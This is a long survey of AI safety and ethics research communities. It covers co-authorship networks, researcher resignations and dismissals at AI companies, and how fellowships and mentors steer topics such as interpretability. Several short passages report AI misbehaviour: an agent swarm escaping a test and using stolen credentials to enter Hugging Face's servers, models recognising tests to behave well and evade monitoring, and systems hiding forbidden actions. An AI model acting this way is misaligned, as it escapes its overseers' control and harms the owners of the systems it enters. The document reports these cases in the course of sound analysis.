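*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* is the largest study of who writes with whom in this area. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences: four on AI and machine learning in general, five on NLP, and three on ethics or security. They used keywords to narrow these to 11,831 papers. Many of those were irrelevant, so they then used a language model to classify whether each paper was mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442. In a check on 120 papers, the model's labels matched one human judge's on 109 and another's on 113.

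Roytburg and Miller then labeled each paper by the keywords it contained. They found only safety terms in 2,874 papers, only ethics terms in 2,959, and both in 609. The safety list includes general words such as "testing" and "honesty", and the ethics list includes "copyright" and "hate speech". The labels therefore describe a paper's vocabulary rather than whose harms it discusses, a question Silva and Oduro examined separately.

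The 6,442 papers had 20,690 authors, of whom only 4,564 (22%) had written two or more. The other 78% have not necessarily left the field, because fast growth can produce such a figure even when nobody leaves. Suppose that 100 people publish their first paper in 2023, 200 in 2024 and 400 in 2025, and that everyone has a 50% chance of publishing another in each later year. At the end of 2025, 25 of the first group, 100 of the second and all 400 of the third have just one paper. That is 525 of 700 authors, or 75%, although all 700 are still working in the field.

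Some of the one-paper authors had also published elsewhere. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and journals, including *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which launched in 2022 and for which Jurgens counts 3,820 papers. Two of the biggest conferences had also not yet released their 2025 papers. Other authors, such as a computer vision specialist who helps with one paper on robustness, had never really entered the field and so can't be said to have left it.

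High shares of one-time authors are common in other subjects too. *Fifteen Years of Learning Analytics Research* (2026) reports a share of about 70% at a single conference. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), on a Brazilian AI conference, reports that 80.5% of authors appear in only one year's proceedings. *Mapping Category Theory* (2026), which covers more than six decades of work in a branch of mathematics, reports a share of just under half. The shares in safety and ethics look normal for a young subject observed at a few conferences.

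### How separate are safety and ethics?

Roytburg and Miller built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1% of the links joined people on the same side. The rates for each side imply that, of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 joined one of each. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to side, about half the links would have been between the two sides.

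Roytburg and Miller tested this with label shuffling. They kept the network as it was, randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels among the authors, and measured homophily again. They repeated this 1,000 times to estimate how much homophily chance alone would produce, and the real figure was far higher. A second test, which kept each author's number of co-authors but changed who those co-authors were, gave the same result.

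These tests leave out one source of homophily. Authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label whatever their preferences. If everyone wrote three papers, each equally likely to be about safety or ethics, two people who shared one paper would have the same majority topic 62.5% of the time, and two who shared two papers would 75% of the time. Shuffling the authors' labels doesn't account for this effect, because it separates the labels from the papers that produced them. A better test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute each author's label. Homophily might well still be higher than chance, but by less than the comparison with 50% suggests.

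Although the authors are divided into two sides, 2,328 of the 4,564 (51%) had used at least one term from each list. An author who had used only safety terms could not be linked to one who had used only ethics terms, because the terms in a joint paper count for both authors. Every link between the sides must therefore involve at least one author who had used terms from both lists.

Roytburg and Miller's other main finding is that very few people connect the safety and ethics communities. Their summary attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but their detailed results are about authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers. The figure is still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so the result mostly describes co-authorship networks in general. If the same people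 were split alphabetically by surname, the connections between the two groups would depend almost as heavily on a few well-connected authors.

The chance that two people are connected at all gives a milder picture of the divide.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

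Of all pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five steps, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were shuffled. Yet an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another given ethics researcher. Ethics researchers seem to be scattered among many small groups, which matters at least as much as their distance from safety researchers.

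*What holds AI safety together?* examines a smaller network of 200 papers within AI safety. Authors who listed different employers on different papers were under 10% of the total but more than 60% of those who most often linked other people. Most had changed jobs in mid-career. Prolific authors have more chances both to list a second employer and to connect others, so moving may not be what made these authors central. Even so, some of the people an employer has lost are still helping to connect researchers in the field.

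### Papers that ignore the other field

The gap between AI safety and AI ethics is wider in citations and discussion than in co-authorship. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model rate how far each of about 3,500 papers engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Three quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field. Only 32 papers, most of them from ethics, rejected the other field's whole approach.

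Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their ratings don't show whether a paper's silence is deliberate. A paper on hidden triggers planted in a model's training data may have no reason to discuss fairness, yet it falls into the same class as one whose writers are avoiding an argument. Silence about the other field is stronger evidence of a refusal in papers on problems the two fields share, including how to explain a model's decisions, build reliable benchmarks and learn what people value. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also see some benefit in separation, because two communities working independently can pursue ideas that a merged one might drop.

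### Barriers to research with people

Publication records can't show abandoned projects. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research that collects data directly from people, through experiments, surveys, interviews or fieldwork. Social scientists bring these methods into the field, and researchers of every background said they would like to use them more.

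The biggest obstacles were practical. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time at 2.6, lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, whereas another said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. Non-profits and companies often have no ethics board to approve studies with human participants. These obstacles would slow down even a social scientist who knew everyone in the field.

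Other obstacles came from colleagues. Technical researchers saw less advantage than social scientists did in studying people, and they collaborated across disciplines the least. Supervisors discouraged several junior researchers from doing the work. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions they cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with people because she expected colleagues to dismiss such studies as women's work.

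Respondents rated the effect on their careers at only 0.93, one of the lowest ratings. The survey probably missed people whose methods had ended their careers, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI and nearly all respondents were still doing research. The interviewees were also more interested in this kind of research than most. The low rating is therefore weak evidence that methods seldom decide who can stay.

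### Exclusion or specialisation

The divide has two plausible explanations. Established safety researchers may keep outsiders away by hiring, funding and writing with people they know. Or safety and ethics researchers may just work on different problems and find co-authors who work on the same problems they do.

The publication data fit specialisation at least as well as exclusion. The two fields' topics differ, the few people who connect them would connect almost any two groups, and half the regular authors have used both vocabularies. The interviews provide some evidence of exclusion, especially for students who depend on one supervisor. Both explanations could be true, since researchers in a field that began with different questions may come to distrust the methods other questions need. Neither study followed people over time, so neither can show whether anyone left because of the divide.

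A cohort study could follow everyone whose first work on safety or ethics, including preprints and forum posts, appeared in, say, 2023. It would record each person's topic, methods and earlier publications. It would then measure their ties to established researchers in the first two years and whether they were still in the field in years three to five, keeping the two periods separate as Zeng and colleagues did.

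The most useful comparison would be between researchers working on a problem that both AI safety and AI ethics study, such as how to explain a model's decisions. If networks exclude people, researchers who lack an established safety co-author or who use interviews instead of code should leave sooner than others with the same topic and a similar record. If people leave because they specialise, that difference should mostly disappear once topics match, and those who stop publishing in safety venues should start publishing in ethics ones. The study should also collect rejected applications for fellowships and grants, because excluded people have usually tried to enter the field, while specialists may never have wanted to.

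There are enough authors for such a study, but someone would have to find out what became of those who stopped publishing. Checking a random sample by hand would be enough to correct the exit rate:

true exit rate = share who stopped publishing × share of those who had really left.

If half the cohort had stopped publishing, and a check of 200 of those who stopped found 120 still working in the field, then the other 80, or 40%, would have left. The true exit rate for the whole cohort would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, give or take about three points.

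## Departures from AI companies and the closing of research groups

When a safety researcher resigns publicly, the departure date is known and doesn't have to be inferred from their last paper. The researcher usually gives a reason too, and sometimes names a new job. Almost all the best-known departures were from a company or from a group that closed, but far fewer of these researchers are known to have left the field.

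### Departures and closures before 2026

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, resigned in late 2020, and he and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic soon afterwards. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with any safety-minded rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. The blogger thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #16* that Amodei gave Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a ranked list of safety demands that included keeping this promise. Anthropic's founders stayed in the field and created many new safety jobs, but their company also joined the race that several people who resigned in 2026 complained about.

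Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders in the same period. Timnit Gebru lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and she said it had fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence that the company had treated Gebru unfairly. Google said she had moved confidential files out of the company. Both stayed in research, Gebru by founding a research institute and Mitchell by joining Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

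In April 2024, Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005. The university's philosophy faculty had stopped the institute from hiring or raising money in 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute's governance researchers had already left to form GovAI as a separate organisation. Measuring exits by the institute's staff count would show a total loss, even though some former members were still doing the same work elsewhere.

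In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. A MIRI researcher who took up policy work left research but stayed in AI safety. That summer, MIRI's agent foundations team, which studied the mathematics of goal-directed reasoning, left to continue its research independently.

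OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned hours later, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after creating it, and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon took a similar job at Anthropic.

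Sutskever's reasons are harder to establish. He had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, then stayed for six months after Altman's return. *OpenAI 2024-2025* interprets the name of his next company, Safe Superintelligence, as an implicit rebuke to OpenAI. But in his farewell message he expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe AI. The company's name and a polite farewell are both weak evidence of why he left.

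### Resignations in 2026

The best-known departures of 2026 involve eleven people. In this table, a dash marks a reason or next step that news coverage leaves unclear.

| Date | Person | Employer and role | Stated reason | Next step | Kind of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, led safeguards research | World crises, pressure on values | Poetry | Field |
| Same week | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, researcher | Adverts in ChatGPT | — | Employer, perhaps field |
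| July | Johannes Heidecke | OpenAI, head of safety systems | — | — | Employer, perhaps field |
| July | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI, chief futurist | — | — | Employer, perhaps field |
| Late August | Joe Benton | Anthropic, safety team | Companies need outside checks | METR | Employer only |
| By 11 September | Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, researcher | Worry about more capable AI | Independent safety research | Employer only |
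| 8 September | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, researcher | Race between companies | — | Employer, perhaps field |
| Late September | David Robinson | OpenAI, led safety transparency work | Company culture | — | Employer, perhaps field |
| By 1 October | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni | OpenAI, safety researchers | Dismissed | — | Employer, perhaps field |

Sharma made the clearest exit from the field. He planned to study poetry, though he could still return to AI safety. Heise online's *AI security expert resigns from Anthropic, says the world is in danger* reports that he expressed alarm in his farewell letter about AI, biological weapons and other global crises. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes a passage in which he wrote that he had seen constant pressure "to set aside what matters most" in himself, at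 Anthropic and in society. This is a mild criticism of Anthropic, since he said the same of himself and society.

Hitzig had a more specific objection, to advertising. According to *AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns*, she resigned on the day OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT and published an essay about her resignation in the New York Times. A dispute about advertising has little to do with AI safety under a narrow definition of the field, but it could count under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer, because adverts in a chatbot might lead a company to manipulate its users.

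Heidecke left in July as OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes his departure as the latest of many safety exits and closures at the company. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in a memo that the safety teams would report to a vice-president of research, according to a Chinese news report, 界面新闻's *OpenAI安全系统负责人据悉将离职* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) places his exit within a wider change of leadership, as other senior people were also leaving. No reason has been stated, so it is unclear whether he objected to the merger, lost his post because of it or had already decided to go.

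The merger could help or harm safety work. Researchers who sit with the people training a model may find it easier to change how the training is done, but they lose a leader who works only on safety and can take objections directly to the top of the company. The merger also makes retention harder to measure, because a researcher could drift from safety to capabilities work without changing managers.

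Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He argues that competition makes every frontier company put too little into safety, because falling behind would harm them too much. He wants companies to limit how fast AI improves, but doubts that governments will support this while outsiders can't see what the companies are building. He chose METR to show that independent checks are possible. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that Engels was also moving to independent safety research.

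Coxon's resignation drew far more attention. His post on X announcing it had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he accused both of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. Yet he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with rivals. He worried about what a company under that pressure would do later, when models that already detect that they are being tested become even harder to monitor.

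Axios and PBS call Coxon a researcher, not a safety researcher. If he had been making models more capable, his resignation wasn't a departure from AI safety. He could be joining the field if he goes on to work on preventing the harm he warned about.

Robinson had helped to run the safety procedures he criticised. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from new models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). In an Atlantic essay, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He thought those failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

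Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which rely on slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI also shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. That decision is some evidence that its safety staff had influence, but it doesn't address Robinson's complaint that the company was moving too fast to catch every problem.

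### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI initially said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

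On 9 October, after the three had published their own account, OpenAI defended the dismissals again. It called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information the researchers had shared. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the fullest report of both accounts.

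Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers.

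Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three because they put safety ahead of its short-term interests. They also warned that OpenAI's internal and public statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

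Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR but told it something he wasn't authorised to share. OpenAI may also have enforced a rule it usually ignores, because these contacts had become inconvenient. To decide between the accounts, an investigator would need to see what each researcher was authorised to share, what they actually sent, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rule.

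According to 爱范儿, Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he thought OpenAI had revealed too little. He considered the kind of information involved crucial to judging whether such a drastic step was justified.

The dismissals could frighten other staff even if they were justified. An employee who doesn't know which exchange led to her colleagues' dismissal may avoid talking to evaluators, even when she has permission. METR's investigations depend partly on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI could reduce the fear by saying what type of information was involved and which rule the three broke, without publishing the information.

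In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. He later said he had sent a planning document to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. As with Mitchell at Google, the employer cited confidentiality and the employee suspected another motive. Outsiders couldn't check either claim because the documents were confidential.

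### Staying, objecting and leaving

Hirschman expected people who care about an organisation to complain before they leave it. Amodei fits this pattern, since he gave Altman his demands while still at OpenAI. So does Leike, who wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time before reaching a breaking point. The three dismissed researchers fit the pattern less well. By their account, they were raising concerns and working with outsiders as part of their jobs, and the company decided when they would leave.

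Coxon's case is different because he didn't think Anthropic was unusually bad. He had moved there from OpenAI, and he blamed a race that neither company could end alone. Complaining to a manager or moving to a third company in the same race can't fix that problem. Hirschman noticed something similar among customers, who may switch back and forth between equally poor firms without making any of them improve. Someone with Coxon's view has more reason to leave the companies altogether and try to influence governments or the public.

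Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to the same danger by staying. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he publicly said Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, writes that Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% and has worked on the problem for almost a decade. So a senior researcher could agree with a very public critic while working at Anthropic, though a junior colleague may not feel as safe doing so.

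Benton also explains why worried colleagues stay. They fear that less conscientious people would replace them, though they also feel that by continuing they may take part in enormous harm. This closely matches Hirschman's description of officials who stayed in government during the Vietnam War. The argument for staying is strongest when a researcher can change decisions, for example by running a test that stops a launch, and much weaker if her replacement would have run the same test.

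Shares in the company give people another reason to stay. Anthropic employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six months, and Coxon told Mills that he left after four. Giving up the shares makes his warning more believable, though he kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. 爱范儿 reports that some readers of Robinson's essay wanted everyone who resigns from an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. That would help readers judge a resignation, though a rich person can still be right about the danger.

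In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the policy. The next month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories offered few details. But people bound by such agreements can't easily supply the details that would make their warnings convincing.

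Because of these agreements, it is unclear whether someone who left OpenAI before May 2024 and kept silent was content or was protecting her shares. Comparing the number of public protests before and after that date would therefore overstate any growth in discontent.

### How many left the field?

Of the eleven people in the 2026 table, one left the field, at least for a time, and two moved to other safety work. The other eight may have left the field or stayed in it, so the share who left could be anywhere from 1 in 11 (9%) to 9 in 11 (82%). Leaving out Hitzig and Coxon, who may not have been safety researchers, gives a range of 11% to 78%.

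The earlier departures suggest the lower part of this range is more likely. Amodei, Leike, Sutskever and MIRI's agent foundations team all went on to work they regarded as making AI safe. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund, which is harder to count as safety work. But famous researchers who leave can raise money or choose between jobs, so they may find it easier to stay in the field than unknown researchers whose teams close.

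Where researchers go also changes what they can do, which a count of those still in the field doesn't show. At METR, Benton can't run experiments on Anthropic's unreleased models unless the company gives him access, but he can publish conclusions that its managers would rather he didn't. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic keeps much the same access to unreleased models, but works under a different company's commercial pressures.

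METR, an independent evaluator, has reportedly had trouble hiring despite offering high pay. If many worried researchers stayed at AI companies only for the salary, METR should be able to attract many of them. Its difficulty suggests that other factors matter too. METR's pay may be high for a non-profit but still lower than a company's offer once shares are included, and some researchers may think they can do more good where the models are built. METR may also want people who can work alone from the start, as the employers Teichman interviewed did.

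METR could find out which explanation is right from its hiring records. If it made 20 offers and 15 people turned them down to stay at AI companies, it would have a problem with pay, access or conviction. If 500 people applied and it made only five offers, all accepted, the problem would be a shortage of qualified applicants or of staff to supervise them. In the first case, raising pay or getting better access to models might persuade people to leave the companies. In the second, training new researchers would help more.

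### The departures nobody reports

News coverage is a biased sample of departures because journalists are more likely to report those that involve conflict. Suppose 110 people leave safety teams in a year, 10 in protest and 100 for ordinary reasons such as a better job, a visa or a new baby. If the press covers five of the protest exits and two of the ordinary ones, protest will account for 71% of reported exits but 9% of all exits. Counting more news stories wouldn't remove this bias.

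The number of unreported exits could well be large. The field's growth is equally consistent with 30 or 120 technical researchers leaving each year. Only one of the eleven people in the 2026 table is known to have left the field, so we can't use the named cases to choose between those figures.

Reports of departures also cluster more than the departures themselves. Benton left in August and had planned to explain his decision later, but Coxon's resignation led him to write about it on 11 September. A count of public statements would therefore show a sudden wave that week. Departures can still cluster too, and the break-ins and escapes of that summer gave people at several companies the same reason to reconsider their jobs.

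A data set built from headlines could show OpenAI losing its head of safety twice in three months. Heidecke was OpenAI's head of safety systems until July, but a Chinese news item, 第一财经's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026), gave Robinson the same title in October. Bloomberg described Robinson more precisely as the leader of transparency work on the safety team.

Robinson wrote that three and a half years at OpenAI made him one of its longest-serving employees. Fast growth can make this true even if few people leave. If a company grew from 500 to 5,000 people in that time and nobody left, only 10% of its staff would have been there as long as he had.

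Journalists have little to report when someone stays at an AI company. Hubinger had worked on alignment for years before his opinion of the danger became news, in a reply to someone who was leaving. People who resigned from AI companies over safety are better known than those who had the same doubts and stayed.

OpenAI is one of the few companies for which there is an estimate of a team's size before people left. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 remained. The difference between these figures is a net change, so the number of departures would be higher if OpenAI had hired anyone in the meantime. Some of those who left could have moved to other teams at OpenAI. Kokotajlo had resigned over safety and no longer had access to the company's staff lists.

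AI companies could publish better figures without naming anyone. Suppose that, of a company's 100 safety staff, eight move to safety jobs elsewhere during the year, five transfer to its product teams, and four leave both the company and the field. Twelve people have left the company and nine have left the field, with four counted in both totals.

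## How membership has shaped research priorities

The people who join or leave a field change what it studies only if several things happen in turn. Recruits must have different interests from the people who stay away, mentors must teach some topics and neglect others, employers must hire for the topics taught, and the resulting work must reach readers. Nobody has followed AI safety researchers through all of these steps. There is some evidence about what mentors offer and a good deal about what conferences publish, but very little about whether employers hire by topic or whether a recruit's background affects what she studies. Other sciences have better evidence on how background affects what researchers study.

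### Backgrounds and topics in other sciences

*Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards to African-American/black scientists* (Hoppe et al., 2019) examined applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 2011 and 2015. The NIH funded 10.7% of applications from Black scientists and 17.7% of those from white scientists. Software sorted the applications into about 150 topics by their wording. Black applicants more often proposed to study communities and populations, and the NIH funded such topics less often than work on basic biological mechanisms. Topic choice accounted for more than 20% of the gap, or about 1.4 of the seven percentage points, after adjusting for applicants' earlier achievements and other differences.

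In 2021, Michael Lauer and colleagues at the NIH reanalysed the applications and found that 10% of the topics accounted for half of all applications from Black scientists. Reviewers rated work on these topics about as highly as other work, but it tended to go to NIH institutes that could fund a smaller share of their applications. The way the NIH divided its money therefore put these scientists at a disadvantage, even if no reviewer disliked their subjects.

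*Intersectional inequalities in science* (Diego Kozlowski and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 5.4 million articles published between 2008 and 2019 by about 1.6 million first authors in the United States. It estimated each author's race from their surname and gender from their first name, and grouped the articles into topics by vocabulary. Authors tended to write more than their share of papers on topics connected with their own group. Minority authors received fewer citations, partly because their topics were cited less and partly because they were cited less than other authors on the same topic. Surnames are a poor guide to race, especially for Black Americans, but the resulting errors would usually hide differences between groups.

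These studies show that researchers' backgrounds correlate with their topics, but not that recruiting different people would change a field's topics, since new recruits may have to work on whatever their grant or supervisor requires. In AI safety, nobody has published a comparison of authors' backgrounds with their topics. The closest evidence is that among MATS applicants, women were more drawn to governance and men to mechanistic interpretability, but applicants don't always get to study what they prefer.

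### What mentors offer newcomers

A fellow's first topic usually comes from a list that mentors have drawn up. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with research themes to find out which topics the field was training new researchers in. Garg had been applying for such places, mostly without success. Garg likens a fellowship project to a bet, because a mentor can name any number of interesting problems in a research agenda but can supervise only a few projects.

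The results of such a count depend on what one counts. SPAR, a part-time programme, listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One of them, on detecting deception and power-seeking inside a model, is labelled as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, so the shares for each theme can add up to more than 100%. A SPAR project also takes much less of people's time than a stream of full-time fellows at MATS.

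Suppose, with invented figures, that a theme accounts for 40 of the 137 SPAR projects and 5 of 50 MATS streams. That is 24% of the entries (45 of 187), but if each SPAR project occupies two people for ten hours a week and each MATS stream three people for forty, the theme gets only 16% of the trainees' time. A list also can't show which projects attracted good applicants, or what the fellows worked on a year later.

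Newcomers do have a choice of topics. For winter 2026, MATS offered streams in empirical research, theory, systems security, biosecurity, policy, forecasting, and founding organisations. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists mentors who work on topics including legal tests of AI systems, the strategies of middle-sized countries, AI's uses in biology, and mechanistic interpretability. Pivotal reports that 70% of its recent fellows were on funded extensions of up to six months, so a topic that a fellow picked for nine weeks could occupy most of a year.

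The number of people each mentor takes on can also change a field's mix of topics. If 40 of 100 mentors work on the same topic and all mentors train equal numbers, 40% of trainees will learn that topic. If those 40 take eight trainees each and the other 60 take three, 320 of the 500 trainees (64%) will learn it. A topic that was easier to supervise would spread this way even if it were no more important than the others.

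### The rise of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, is a good test of these ideas because many people entered it quickly and two leading teams have since stopped mainly pursuing its original goal. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

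Nanda has trained many of them himself. He described one round of his MATS stream in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*. Each applicant spent about 12 hours on an interpretability problem. Around 32 of them then got five paid weeks of online study, and the best eight or so went on to a 12-week research phase, in which they wrote papers in pairs and each pair met Nanda for an hour and a half a week. The roughly 24 who didn't go on had still spent five weeks learning interpretability rather than another subject.

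Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who both study language models, think demand from students and funders also drew professors into mechanistic interpretability. Students wanted supervisors in the field, and some academics who already studied language models took up the label. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza," they wrote in a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes. In their account, newcomers and senior researchers influence each other's choice of topics. Transformer also reports complaints from natural language processing researchers that the newcomers ignored mainstream conferences and reinvented existing methods.

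Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, puts more of the blame on leaders. He called the surge of interest in interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and "associated grantmakers", according to Transformer. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic who is evidently Hendrycks complained of a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who did much to start this line of research. The critic had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open safety problems, so the doubts were not just hindsight. But doubting the method early doesn't show that the critic is right about why people chose it.

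### Two teams change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, that over the past year it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chose problems that mattered for the safety of advanced AI and where its skills gave it an advantage, and it measured progress by performance on practical tasks.

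The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools meant to break a model's internal activity into many features that people can recognise. It had judged them by how accurately they reproduced the original activity while using few features at a time. Nobody knew what these scores meant for understanding the model, and the team later considered it a mistake to rely on them. It learned more from practical tests. The researchers had expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. The tools also did badly at making models forget particular knowledge, though they helped researchers find things they were not looking for.

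Other interpretability work had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests, but it had also become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found the internal activity that went with this recognition and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda and his co-authors used this work to argue for the new approach because it needed only a partial understanding of the model.

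Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favoured work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read their written reasoning may miss more problems. Another was the need to find out why AI systems had attacked real computers and tried to hide forbidden actions.

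Both teams changed their priorities without first replacing their researchers, which counts against a simple version of the claim that a team's members determine its research topics. But the researchers' skills still influenced what they did next. Google DeepMind's researchers looked for problems where interpretability experience would help, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urged others with the same background to do the same. A team of economists that lost confidence in its methods would presumably have chosen different problems.

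Some researchers thought the new approach itself reflected who had joined the field. One, commenting on the announcement, suggested that effective altruism had taught his generation to ask about a project's expected impact too early. He thought major discoveries usually came from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people had never believed safety required a complete theory of intelligence. A third pointed out that curiosity had also helped create dangerous AI.

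The team's account gives some reason to doubt that effective altruism was decisive. The team credits academics as well as the safety community with similar ideas, and poor experimental results could have led people with other beliefs to the same conclusion. The change was also far from universal. MATS's *Lee Sharkey* page describes a stream still devoted to better ways of reverse-engineering models, partly for safety and partly because Sharkey finds them extremely interesting to study. The *shallow review of technical ai safety 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on the pragmatic approach, or 5 to 10% of the technical staff in the 2025 headcount.

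### Why so many people chose it

Interpretability is popular partly because a student can study a small model on modest hardware and have results within days, which suits a 12-week fellowship. Other topics that need few resources are popular too, which supports this explanation. Silva and Oduro found that, of 2,182 safety papers, 761 (35%) were on interpretability, 422 on red-teaming and 398 on alignment training. Red-teaming often needs little more than access to a model and some ingenuity.

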